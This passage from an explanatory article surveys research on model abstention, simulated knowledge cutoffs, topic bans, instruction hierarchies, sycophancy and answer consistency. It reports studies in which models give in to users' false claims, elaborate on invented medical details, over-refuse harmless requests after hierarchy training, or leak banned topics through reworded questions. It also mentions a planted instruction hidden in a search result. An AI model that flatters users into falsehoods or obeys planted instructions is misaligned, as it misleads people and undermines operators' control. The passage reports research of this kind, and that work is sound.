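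| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if mistakes cost 0 | Score if mistakes cost 1 | Score if mistakes cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 59 | 41 | 0 | 59 | 18 | −64 |
| Answer above 50% | 56 | 14 | 30 | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| Answer above 75% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

The 50% threshold is worth using because it avoids 27 mistakes and loses only 3 right answers. Raising it to 75% avoids another 12 mistakes but loses 18 right answers. The higher threshold might suit a chatbot that gives drug doses, but users of a quiz app would probably find the app useless with it. Anthropic's instruction to say "I don't know" rather than guess, quoted earlier, gives no threshold, so it leaves this choice to the model.

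The prompt sets the threshold t, but the model's confidence p has to come from its weights. If the model in the example were 80% confident in the answers it gets right only 60% of the time, a 75% threshold would not stop it from giving them. It would make 14 mistakes instead of 2, and score 14 instead of 32.

There is good evidence that models have an internal signal of confidence that they can use to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. The models first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain, and the researchers recorded the probability of each chosen answer. They then let the models abstain by answering "5" and told them that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The models abstained mainly on questions where their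 confidence had been low. Adding a high-confidence pattern to Gemma's internal vectors made it abstain less, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more. The researchers also told the models to answer only when their confidence was above a stated threshold, which they varied, and the models used their internal confidence to apply it.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in words. These ratings helped predict when the model would abstain, but they were worse than the answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The same cautious instruction also affected models very differently. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

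An operator can also apply the threshold outside the prompt. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer every question, and a separate step decided whether to show the answer. They used Kalai and colleagues' rule with all the scores multiplied by (1 − t). In the simpler of two versions, the original model judged whether its own answer was true, and the researchers used 500 graded examples to convert that judgement into a probability. In the other, they first trained a copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 graded ones.

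On a set of trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the trained judge raised the share of questions the system answered from 20% to 31% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23% to 14.5%. Moving the threshold alone cannot normally improve both figures. But on a second set of questions, the system with the trained judge still scored worse than one that always abstained, because its confidence estimates did not transfer well enough to the new kind of question.

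### What happens when a prompt asks for abstention

An instruction to admit ignorance can prevent poor answers even without a stated threshold. In *Can you prompt LLMs to admit when they don't know the answer?*, the programmer Shaw (2025) asked GPT-4o for a ten-line program to calculate tides in three places. With the default prompt, it produced code that plotted the same sine wave for every location. After Shaw added an instruction to reply with a shrugging emoji if it didn't know the answer, it replied with the emoji. With the same instruction, it still wrote a working program for a card game. But in a live demonstration, Shaw saw a model claim not to know the answer to a question it had answered before.

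*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain on a set of 50 questions. The instruction alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering any question they should have declined, but both also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave unsupported answers in 6% of cases. This agrees with *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), which found that strict instructions to abstain helped powerful models more than small ones.

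*AbstentionBench* (2025) covers a wider range of cases, including questions with false premises or missing information. A system prompt that encouraged abstention made models abstain more often without causing many more needless refusals, but the paper concludes that such a prompt is unlikely to fix the underlying lack of reasoning about uncertainty. It also found that models trained to reason at length solved more problems but were worse at abstaining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a partial explanation. When these models faced an unsolvable problem, their internal vectors contained the information that it had no solution, but the models often did not say so in their answers. A prompt that asks them to say when a problem is unsolvable might therefore help in such cases.

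How much an instruction to admit uncertainty can improve a model's replies depends on how the model behaves without it. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models on their knowledge of people, places and other subjects, and sorted the replies into correct ones, abstentions and hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both answered correctly in 38.8% of cases. But Llama hallucinated in 30% and Gemma in 59%, because Llama abstained in 31% and Gemma in less than 3%. Some benchmarks, such as *AA-Omniscience* (2025), leave out correct replies and define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the remaining replies. By that definition, Llama's rate is 49% and Gemma's is 96%.

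Gemma therefore makes many guesses that an operator could try to remove. Other models may already abstain too much. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, two commercial models from 2025, each declined to answer about half the questions in the same test. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model which declines to answer should at least tell users where to find reliable information.

A model can also decline most of the questions it should and still attempt most of the answerable ones. In *Know2Guess* (2026), which used a standard prompt throughout, Qwen3-8B abstained on every question it was supposed to decline, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. Llama 3 8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, declined 92% of those questions and under 6% of the answerable ones. It still answered only 48% of the answerable questions correctly, since abstaining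 at the right time does not add to what a model has learned. All these models are smaller than the ones behind today's leading chatbots, which may be better or worse at knowing when to abstain.

Medicine provides a harder test, because the question itself may contain the error. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases that each contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. On average, the six models tested elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of cases. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a simple warning, lowered this to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to always pick the most probable token did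 not significantly help. This suggests that a reply accepting the false detail was often the most probable one, and that random sampling was not the main cause of the errors.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?*. Without the warning, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, which was worse than GPT-4o. With the warning, it did so in under 8%. A newer model may therefore be no more likely to question false details by default, but much better at following an instruction to question them. The researchers scored only how models handled the invented detail, so these figures don't show how often the warning also made a model question a genuine test result, which a hospital would need to know before adopting the prompt.

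### Answering as if a fact were unknown

Sometimes an operator wants a model to ignore correct information it has learned. For example, a bank may want to know how well a model would have predicted share prices between 2010 and 2015. The model's training data probably covers those years, so it might make good predictions only by recalling what happened. Retraining it without the later documents would be expensive, so the bank may instead try a prompt such as "Assume your knowledge ends in 2010".

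Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested such prompts on three kinds of question:

- Direct questions ask about the fact that has changed. With a cutoff in 2022, the model should name Joe Biden as US president, not Donald Trump.
- Questions about word meanings ask for a definition. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
- Indirect questions have an answer that depends on a later event which the question does not mention. With a cutoff in 2018, the model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because nobody yet knew that the COVID-19 pandemic would delay them to 2021.

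Across DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, the prompts succeeded on about 82.5% of direct questions and 70% of word meanings, but only 19.2% of indirect questions. The next table compares two of these models with two that write out their reasoning before they answer, using the first of the two prompts that Gao and colleagues tried.

| Model | Direct questions | Word meanings | Indirect questions |
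|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% |

A direct question gives the model a clue about what to ignore. "Who is the president?" together with "2022" points to an answer that appears in many documents from that year. The Olympics question contains no such clue. The weights link "Tokyo Olympics" directly to "2021". To reject that answer, the model has to infer that the date depends on a pandemic that, under the instruction, has not happened. Reasoning models can make this inference before they answer, which probably explains their advantage.

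The figures for word meanings are weaker evidence than they look. Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the prompt moved the definition any closer to the old meaning. A model could pass while still mentioning the video app, and random changes in wording would sometimes pass too.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had the model first state its cutoff in one short sentence and then recall relevant facts, with their dates, in another. On indirect questions, this raised the share of correct answers from 51% to 66% for GPT-4o and from 39% to 59% for Llama 3.3 70B. The baselines are higher than in the earlier study partly because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

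Adding "Let's think step by step" instead halved GPT-4o's success on these questions, to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning brings up later events, which become part of the context and make the forbidden answer more probable. The reasoning models did well, but they had extensive training in checking their reasoning, while GPT-4o only received an extra sentence in its prompt. The same sentence made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

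Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs between zero and nine years before the event. The plain instruction worked in 72% of cases, and the version with both added sentences worked in 90%. Here, step-by-step reasoning raised the plain instruction's success rate to 82%. But the correct answer was "No" under every cutoff, so a prompt that made the model deny everything would have scored 100%. The test shows that the model can suppress an event, but not that it can still recall events from before the cutoff.

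Researchers have also tried prompting as a form of unlearning. Gao and colleagues cite Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), who proposed "in-context unlearning", in which the prompt alone guides a model to behave as if it had not learned certain examples. The method is attractive as a baseline because it takes little compute and works on models that a company can only reach through a provider. A method that changes the weights takes more compute, so it ought to do better. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Asai and colleagues ran that comparison, but their results show that it should include questions where the forgotten fact only affects the answer to something else. A prompt can fail on these even when it looks successful on questions that ask for the fact by name.

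Telling a model to disregard private information is not enough to protect privacy, even if the model follows the instruction perfectly in tests, because anyone who can remove or override the instruction may recover the information from the weights. A bank testing a model's forecasts on past events doesn't have to guard against such a person, but it does need the model to disregard the effects of an event as well as the event itself. If a model told to forget the pandemic still predicts low airline revenue for 2020, it will seem better at forecasting than it is.

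### Why topic bans have blurred edges

An operator may not want the model to discuss a subject. Public chatbots such as America.gov refuse some questions, and the easiest way to produce a refusal is an instruction like "Do not discuss where the Eiffel Tower stands." A conventional program could block every message that contains the words "Eiffel Tower", but a language model has to classify each question as inside or outside the banned topic, so it refuses with some probability.

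Kumaran and colleagues described abstention with an S-shaped curve, in which the probability of abstaining changes gradually as confidence passes a threshold. The same kind of curve gives a simple picture of a topic ban:

p(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − b)/s))

Here r is how closely the question resembles the banned topic, from 0 to 1. The boundary, b, is the resemblance at which the model refuses half the time, and s sets how gradually the refusal rate changes around b. The resemblance scores below are invented, and s is 0.1.

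| Question | Resemblance | Refusals with boundary at 0.5 | Refusals with boundary at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | 0.9 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Which river flows past the Eiffel Tower? | 0.6 | 73% | 95% |
| Who was Gustave Eiffel? | 0.4 | 27% | 73% |
| How high is Mont Blanc? | 0.1 | 2% | 12% |

With the boundary at 0.5, the ban works on the obvious question, but about a quarter of the time the model answers the question about the river, which reveals the location. A stricter instruction ("Never discuss anything related to the Eiffel Tower") moves the boundary to 0.3 and stops most of these leaks, but it also makes the model refuse most questions about Gustave Eiffel and some about a mountain. As with the abstention threshold, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

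Near the boundary between answering and refusing, a rewording that raises the resemblance from 0.4 to 0.6 turns a probable answer into a probable refusal. Even without rewording, the same question can get an answer one time and a refusal the next, because the software usually draws tokens at random. A user who sees both may wrongly suspect that the operator has changed the rules.

To reduce both kinds of error together, the operator has to make s smaller by making the classification more precise. A definition of the topic should help, and so should examples of what is forbidden and what is allowed, much as the "retain" demonstrations in in-context editing protected neighbouring facts. For the Eiffel Tower, the prompt could list the river and the metro station as forbidden and the engineer's biography as allowed. The biography might still mention Paris, so the operator would also have to check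 the permitted answers.

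## System prompt, user message and conversation in conflict

An operator writes only the opening part of a conversation. If the system prompt tells a chatbot to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and a user writes "Use real geography, please," the model cannot follow both instructions. The user could also insist that the tower is in Paris without giving any instruction. Developers train models to put the operator's instructions first, but that priority does not determine whether the operator or the user is right about a fact.

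### How developers teach the ranking

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave an operator's system prompt the same priority as text from users and web pages. They compared this to a computer where every program has full access to the machine. At OpenAI, they developed a ranking that puts the system prompt first, the user's message second and the output of tools such as web search last.

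A model should follow lower-ranked instructions when they are compatible with higher-ranked ones. A car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not agree to sell a car for $1. Wallace and colleagues therefore generated two kinds of training example for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" across several messages and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if the lower-ranked one were absent, or to refuse if it had no other way to proceed. The trained model followed its system prompt much better, though it sometimes refused harmless requests.

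OpenAI has since added a level, and its *Instruction hierarchy challenge* gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. The system message now carries OpenAI's own rules. A company that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model writes the developer message, so what most people would call the company's system prompt ranks second. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a user who asks for a roast should get one, despite a default policy against abuse. Under the Model Spec itself (OpenAI, 2025), models should obey developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer reply.

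Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The instruction mentioned earlier, to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline, limits B to replies that recommend it. If the user asks for an answer in Spanish, B shrinks to the replies that are also in Spanish. If the user asks for the old NEDA number and nothing else, no reply satisfies both instructions, so the request leaves B unchanged.

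The rule determines which replies earn a reward during training, but no software computes these sets when a chatbot answers a question. Guo and colleagues had a second model write conflicting user messages that targeted the current weaknesses of the model in training, and they used a short program to check each reply. They kept the tasks easy, such as including the word "kiwi", so that a failure would mean the model had followed the wrong instruction. In some tasks the instructions only seemed to conflict. For example, the system message might give a password and say that it was not confidential, so a model that refused to repeat it earned no reward.

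After this training, GPT-5 Mini followed the system message over the user's 95% of the time, up from 84%, and the developer's message over the user's 95% of the time, up from 83%. It still followed the system message over the developer's 86% of the time. The model also became slightly less pleasant to use, since graders preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

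Other groups have varied the training method. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how the system and user messages relate before they answer. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of instructions and penalises violations of the top levels most. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses programs to carry out each of two conflicting text-processing instructions, which gives the model one right and one wrong reply to learn from.

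Using programs as graders avoids a bias in AI judges. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when a system prompt and a user disagreed, judge models tended to prefer the reply that obeyed the user. On examples drawn from one set of such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Using these judges to reward replies could train a model to put the user's instructions above the system prompt.

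### How often the system prompt wins

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow the system prompt over the user message, using conflicts simple enough for a program to score. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences while the user asked for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. Other conflicts set French against English, or capitals against lower case. The 1,200 tests covered 100 writing tasks, six kinds of conflict and both ways of assigning the two instructions to the system prompt and the user. The researchers also ran the tests in a longer, more realistic form.

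The table gives the share of replies that followed only the system prompt's instruction. The emphasised version added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt. The average covers six versions of the test.

| Model | Single instruction, no conflict | Conflict, simple version | Conflict, emphasised | Average under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
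| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |

The models could follow each instruction alone, so the conflict caused most of the failures. These included replies that followed the user's instruction and replies that satisfied neither instruction, such as one in both French and English. Some models favoured one option over another whichever instruction had priority, and all six favoured lower case over capitals. The models seldom mentioned the conflict. GPT-4o did so in 12% of cases, and in those it almost never followed the user's instruction. Geng and colleagues think this reflects OpenAI's hierarchy training.

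They also asked whether models respond better to ordinary signs of status. They put both instructions in the user's message and attributed each to a different source: a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a blog, or 90% of experts and a minority.

| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
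| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 61.5% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social authority, expertise and consensus influence models more reliably than the system role does, but their figures support a weaker claim. Each instruction got the high-status label as often as the low-status one, so a model that ignored the labels and always obeyed the same instruction would score 50%. Qwen's scores are all below that, and they may exceed the 10.1% it scored in the system prompt test only because neither instruction was in the system prompt. GPT-4o mini does seem to have responded to the labels. Claude's 53.2% for consensus is the average of 75.6% with the instructions in one order and 30.8% in the other, so order mattered more than consensus. Geng and colleagues did not test an expert's instruction in the user message against an instruction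 in the system prompt, which is the case an operator would worry about.

Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system prompt and user. On average, they followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts, with each type of requirement weighted equally. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, Grok 4.20 92.7%, DeepSeek V3.1 71.1% and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. The tests differ from those in *Control Illusion*, so comparing the percentages gives only a rough measure of progress, but the different tests alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

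The category most relevant to factual control is what McCauley and colleagues call content fidelity, in which the system prompt requires accurate and complete reporting of some information and the user asks for something else. On average, models followed the system prompt 84.5% of the time, with GPT 5.4 at 98.8% and Qwen 3 235B at 55.5%. They had the most trouble keeping details the system prompt required, which they did only 68.7% of the time, and were better at observing limits on topic and opinion, at 93.8%. An operator can therefore expect more success in keeping a chatbot on topic than in making it mention every required fact.

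The wording of the system prompt made a large difference. Models followed a plain instruction in 78.3% of cases, and in 93.2% when the prompt told them to ignore attempts to override it. When the prompt also dictated the exact refusal to give, the score fell to 85.0%, partly because a reply now had to contain that refusal to pass. DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6% to 41.1% with this addition. An operator who needs the model to follow the rule may do better not to dictate the exact refusal.

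Two further studies of open models show how much the ranking depends on training. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that some of its eight models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and some gave the same results whichever message contained an instruction. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. However, its internal vectors contained a readable signal of which message the model would follow, and strengthening that signal raised genuine compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The researchers tested this on one model and four conflicts, all about format or style.

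*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) analysed nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. When one message contained two conflicting lines and the model followed only one, it was usually the first. When the lines were in separate messages, the Qwen models often followed the later one. Only gpt-oss, OpenAI's open family, followed a policy at the start of the system message in most of its conflicts with later lines. The order of the lines would not matter if software enforced the ranking. The models have instead learned a mixture of tendencies based on position, message boundaries and role, which varies with the developer's training.

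### When the user disputes a fact

A user who writes "No, it's in Rome" has given no instruction, so the ranking of instructions doesn't determine what the model should do. Low-ranked text often contains facts the model should use. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, a search result contains a basketball score and a planted instruction, and the model should report the score but ignore the instruction. A user may also know something the model doesn't.

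But models also give way to users who are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues (2024) showed that assistants can favour agreement with a user over the truth. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens after a model has given in. Their procedure, Knowledge Answer Divergence, works as follows:

1. The model answers a factual question and a reworded version of it. The question is eligible only if both answers are correct.
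2. The user proposes a plausible wrong answer in up to four turns, which contradict the model, assert the wrong answer confidently, insist on it, and appeal to an authority.
3. The researchers stop at the first reply that explicitly adopts the wrong answer and save the conversation.
4. They continue from that saved point in several separate ways, so that one follow-up question cannot affect another.

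In one case, Llama 3.2 3B twice answered that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Sarajevo, then accepted Belgrade under pressure. When asked again in the same conversation, it mentioned Sarajevo but did not commit to it. In a new conversation, it confidently answered Sarajevo.

The main experiment tested eight small models on 1,500 questions. The models were compressed and ran on a local computer. The last two columns cover only the cases in which the model had adopted the wrong answer.

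| Model | Eligible questions | Adopted the wrong answer | Correct again in the same conversation | Correct in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 22 | 90.9% | 45.0% | 85.0% |
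| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 67 | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 174 | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |

Llama 3.2 3B and the 7B DeepSeek model switched from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure about equally often, but DeepSeek returned to the right answer every time someone asked again. Llama did so in only 24 of 300 cases, so it ended without the right answer on 276 of the 313 questions it had previously answered correctly twice. A test that stopped at the first wrong answer would have rated the two models as nearly equal.

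The follow-up questions in the last two columns had different wording, which could account for part of the gap. Dutta and colleagues therefore took 46 of Llama 3.2 3B's cases and changed only the conversation before the final question. The model answered correctly in 16 cases with the full conversation, 42 with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, and 41 in a new conversation. The stored fact was evidently still available, but the text of the argument kept the model from stating it. The corresponding differences in the Qwen and DeepSeek models were too small to distinguish from chance.

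Telling the model to forget the argument didn't solve the problem. In an earlier run, Llama answered correctly in only 7 of the 46 cases when it had the full conversation, even though the final question came with the instruction "Answer now from your own knowledge, disregarding any prior claims". Presenting the false claims as unverified quotations helped more. In 167 saved conversations from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, the models repeated the false answer 70 times when it appeared in the history as an assertion and 13 times when it appeared as an unverified quotation.

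The wording of the challenge also affected the adoption rates. Two of the researchers wrote twelve other versions of a single challenge, and on average these produced 13 to 29 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the standard wording, depending on the model. Alternative system prompts made no statistically reliable difference, although that comparison used only 50 questions. All the rates exclude facts that a model could not state correctly in two wordings, and these facts accounted for at least 79% of the questions for every model.

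Larger models adopted the wrong answer far less often. Dutta and colleagues ran the procedure on six models through commercial providers, using a separate set of 300 questions. The rate was 4.0% of eligible cases for Gemma 4 31B, 8.0% for GPT-OSS 120B and 21.6% for Qwen 3.8 27B. It was 10.4% for the previous Qwen release of the same size, so newer models are not always more resistant. None of the six is among the strongest commercial models, and the 95.8% rate for Llama 3.2 3B is not a reliable forecast for those stronger models.

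### Resisting false corrections and accepting true ones

An operator could try to make a chatbot keep its answers when users disagree, but a model that never changed its answer would also reject true corrections. When users supplied a true correction without evidence, three of the small models accepted it in 108 of 115 cases. When users made a false claim and attached a checked passage that contradicted it, those models gave the right answer in only 24 of 115 cases. They mostly followed the user's claim and took little account of the evidence.

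Dutta and colleagues also tried an automatic safeguard. Whenever a model changed its answer, the software asked the question again in two new conversations and showed the result only if both answers agreed. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of genuine corrections, the number of right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the new conversations no longer contained the correction. That loss would be far too great for a chatbot that has to learn about events after its knowledge cutoff from the conversation.

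### Do instructions fade in a long conversation?

Operators often worry that a system prompt loses influence as a conversation grows. A plausible reason is that it becomes a smaller share of the text that can affect each new token. A 500-token system prompt makes up half of a 1,000-token context but only 1% of a 50,000-token one, and the user's messages and the model's own replies make up more and more of the rest.

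The test results above provide little evidence about this. *IH-Benchmark* and *Control Illusion* both give the model a single user message, so GPT 5.4's 98.3% was measured at the start of a conversation. McCauley and colleagues acknowledge that tests with several turns might show more.

Dutta and colleagues varied the length of the conversation, but they tracked a user's false claim, not an operator's instruction. In 47 cases where ordinary disagreement had led Llama 3.2 3B to a wrong answer, it gave the right answer 24 times when asked immediately and 33 times after five unrelated exchanges. The claim seems to have lost some influence as the conversation went on. An instruction in a system prompt might weaken in the same way, but models are trained to follow system prompts, and that training does not apply to a user's claims. The result also comes from one small model and could easily be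 chance.

Spreading an argument over several turns can also make it more effective. Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the wrong answer 27 percentage points more often when the same points came one at a time than when they all came in the last message. The other two models in that comparison showed no reliable difference.

An operator can check whether an instruction's effect fades by asking the same factual question at the start of a conversation and again after 20 and 50 exchanges. If the answer changes, repeating the instruction close to the latest question may help, at least with models such as Qwen that often favour the later of two messages.

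## Why the same question gets different answers

The same question can get different answers in two new conversations a minute apart, so an answer that changes between the first exchange and the fiftieth does not prove that an instruction has faded. This variation is one possible reason for the mixed answers of public chatbots such as America.gov. The likely cause depends on whether the model received exactly the same text both times. If it did, the difference came from random sampling, the arithmetic on the servers or the way the company runs the chatbot. If the text changed, the reason may be the wording, the answer format, the order of the options or the language, even without pressure from the user.

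### When the text is identical

Random sampling is the simplest cause. Before the software draws a token, it divides each token's raw score by a setting called the temperature, T:

p(token) = e^(score / T) / (sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 70% and "Lyon" 30%, two conversations will get different answers 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9, which raises Paris to 84% and cuts the disagreement to 26%. At temperature zero the software takes the most probable token every time, so the disagreement should disappear.

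Some variation can remain in practice even when the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs billions of additions for each token, usually with far fewer digits. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can affect how the software splits up the sums. The same question may therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. This makes no difference when one token has a wide lead, but it can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Operators who run a model on their own machines can use software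 that always adds in the same order, though it is usually slower.

The way a company runs its chatbot can cause larger differences. If the software caches replies, it may keep giving the old number for the closed eating disorder helpline in response to one popular wording after the operator has corrected the prompt, while other wordings get the new number. A company may also send some questions to a smaller, cheaper model or test a new version on some of its users, so two people who type the same question get answers from different weights. The user also sees only part of the context. The date, remembered details about the user and fresh search results can differ between conversations that look the same on the screen. An operator who records the full context, model version and temperature with each reply can tell these cases apart, but a user usually can't.

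### When the text changes

Rewording a question changes the model's context, so the model computes different probabilities for the answer, even if a person would consider the two questions equivalent. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this, because it only makes the model repeat its answer to the same exact wording. Before today's chatbots existed, Elazar and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased factual statements, and found that language models often completed the paraphrases inconsistently. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only trivial details of a prompt's formatting and saw accuracy move by up to 76 percentage points. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies as forerunners.

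The answer format can matter as much as the question. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a science test on which changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

The order of the options also affects the answer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, using six wordings and both orders of the names. They also asked for each river's length separately. The models often chose the river that was shorter by their own figures, and comparing those figures would have given more correct answers. The researchers then balanced the data so that the order of the names, the fame of the rivers and other possible shortcuts varied independently. Order was the strongest shortcut in every model. Qwen3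 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct river was in the position it favoured. Larger models relied more on their figures, and so did models of every size when they wrote out their reasoning. An operator may therefore get better comparisons by having the model state both lengths before it chooses.

The language of the question could also affect whether the model gives the right answer, since a fact about a small Polish town may appear on many Polish pages and hardly any English ones. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) cites work by Gan and colleagues that documents sensitivity to the language of the prompt. An operator whose users write in several languages should test important facts in each one.

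### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. For N questions,

accuracy = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Consistency compares the model's answers with each other, so it requires no answer key. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get the same answer. If a question has V wordings, and n of them get a particular answer, then

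agreement = (sum of n × (n − 1) over all the different answers) / (V × (V − 1))

For example, if four of six wordings get "Paris" and two get "Lyon", agreement is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 47%. The model's consistency is the average agreement over all questions.

The two measures can diverge widely. Suppose an operator asks ten yes-or-no questions in their original wording and in five rewordings, with these results:

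| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Rewording 4 | Rewording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 6 | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 7 | wrong | right | right | right | right | right |
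| 8 | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Accuracy hardly changes, even though four of the ten answers change between the original and the first rewording. Two go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, so the total stays the same. Consistency is 75%. Only three questions get the right answer every time, while eight get it at least once. An operator who looked only at the bottom row would think the wording made little difference.

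### How often rewording changes the answer

Faghih and colleagues found this pattern in 13 models on four sets of questions, two factual and two mathematical. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rewordings, and automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning or stayed too close to the original. Human annotators examined about 1,250 question pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that both questions meant the same thing. The researchers used deterministic decoding, which rules out random sampling as a cause.

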